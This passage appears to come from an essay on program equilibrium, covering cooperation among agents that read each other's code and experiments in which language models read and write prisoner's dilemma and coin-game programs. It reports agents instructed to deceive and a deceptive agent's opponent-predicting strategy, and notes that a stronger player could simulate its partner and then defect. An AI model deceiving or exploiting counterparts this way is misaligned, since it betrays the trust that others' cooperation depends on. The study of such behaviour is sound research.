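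Part of the motivation was the size of modern AI models. If two models read each other in full, at least one has to read a model at least as large as itself. Both can easily read a single number, however much they differ in power.

Suppose two programs in a prisoner's dilemma both receive a number that measures how different they are, and both cooperate when it is low and defect when it is high. If one player changes its program to defect more often, the number rises. The partner then defects more often too, which can make the change unprofitable. Oesterheld describes some results in which this kind of limited information produces only good equilibria.

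A stronger player could still undermine cooperation by simulating its partner after seeing the number that measures how different their programs are. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would then have a reason to defect. But a program that did this would differ from its partner's, so a good measure should reveal this to the partner. A measure based only on past choices might not, if the stronger player had never used its simulation before. Someone also has to compute the number, and an accurate measure might show that a very strong agent and a very weak one are too different for either to cooperate.

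### Language models that write and read programs

Until recently, nearly all the work on players who read each other's code was theoretical. Large language models can now write programs to play these games and read an opponent's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models read programs. They collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated.

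| Model | Original code | With every name scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6 per cent correct | 84.2 per cent correct |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 86.3 per cent correct | 81.7 per cent correct |
| **GPT-4.1** | 85.1 per cent correct | 83.8 per cent correct |
| **Qwen 2.5 (7B)** | 75.1 per cent correct | 65.6 per cent correct |

DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and Qwen were prompted to reason step by step, which o4-mini does by default. Scrambling the names of functions and variables removed most clues to a program's purpose, so the models' answers did not depend only on recognising a familiar name. Programs that made random choices were harder to classify. Newer models would probably score higher.

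In a second experiment, language models wrote the programs. In each of ten stages, two agents submitted programs that played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. The programs received each other's code as input, and each agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times. They instructed agents to maximise their payoff, to do so without deception, or to use deception where it helped.

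The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs used their opponents' code much more in the first stage than in later ones. The agents still adapted between stages, and only 9.9 per cent of the later programs showed no sign of reacting to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation over ten rounds by responding to past moves alone, so cooperation in this experiment is weak evidence for the methods that depend on reading code.

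One deceptive agent in the coin game wrote a program that predicted its opponent. For each possible move, the program worked out how a greedy opponent would reply, then chose the move that led to the best score. It used a simple model of the opponent instead of running the opponent's code, so it was closer to B's crude forecast than to A's simulation.

The same model, Kimi-K2, wrote the programs on both sides, so the experiment does not test simulation by a stronger partner. Neither of its games was a stag hunt. The reading test is more informative about what a weaker hunter could do. Even Qwen, with only 7 billion parameters, judged 75 per cent of the original programs correctly. With Skyrms's payoffs, a hunter needs 75 per cent confidence that a program that looks cooperative will cooperate. Qwen's overall accuracy does not measure this, because it also counts the programs that Qwen correctly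 expected to defect.
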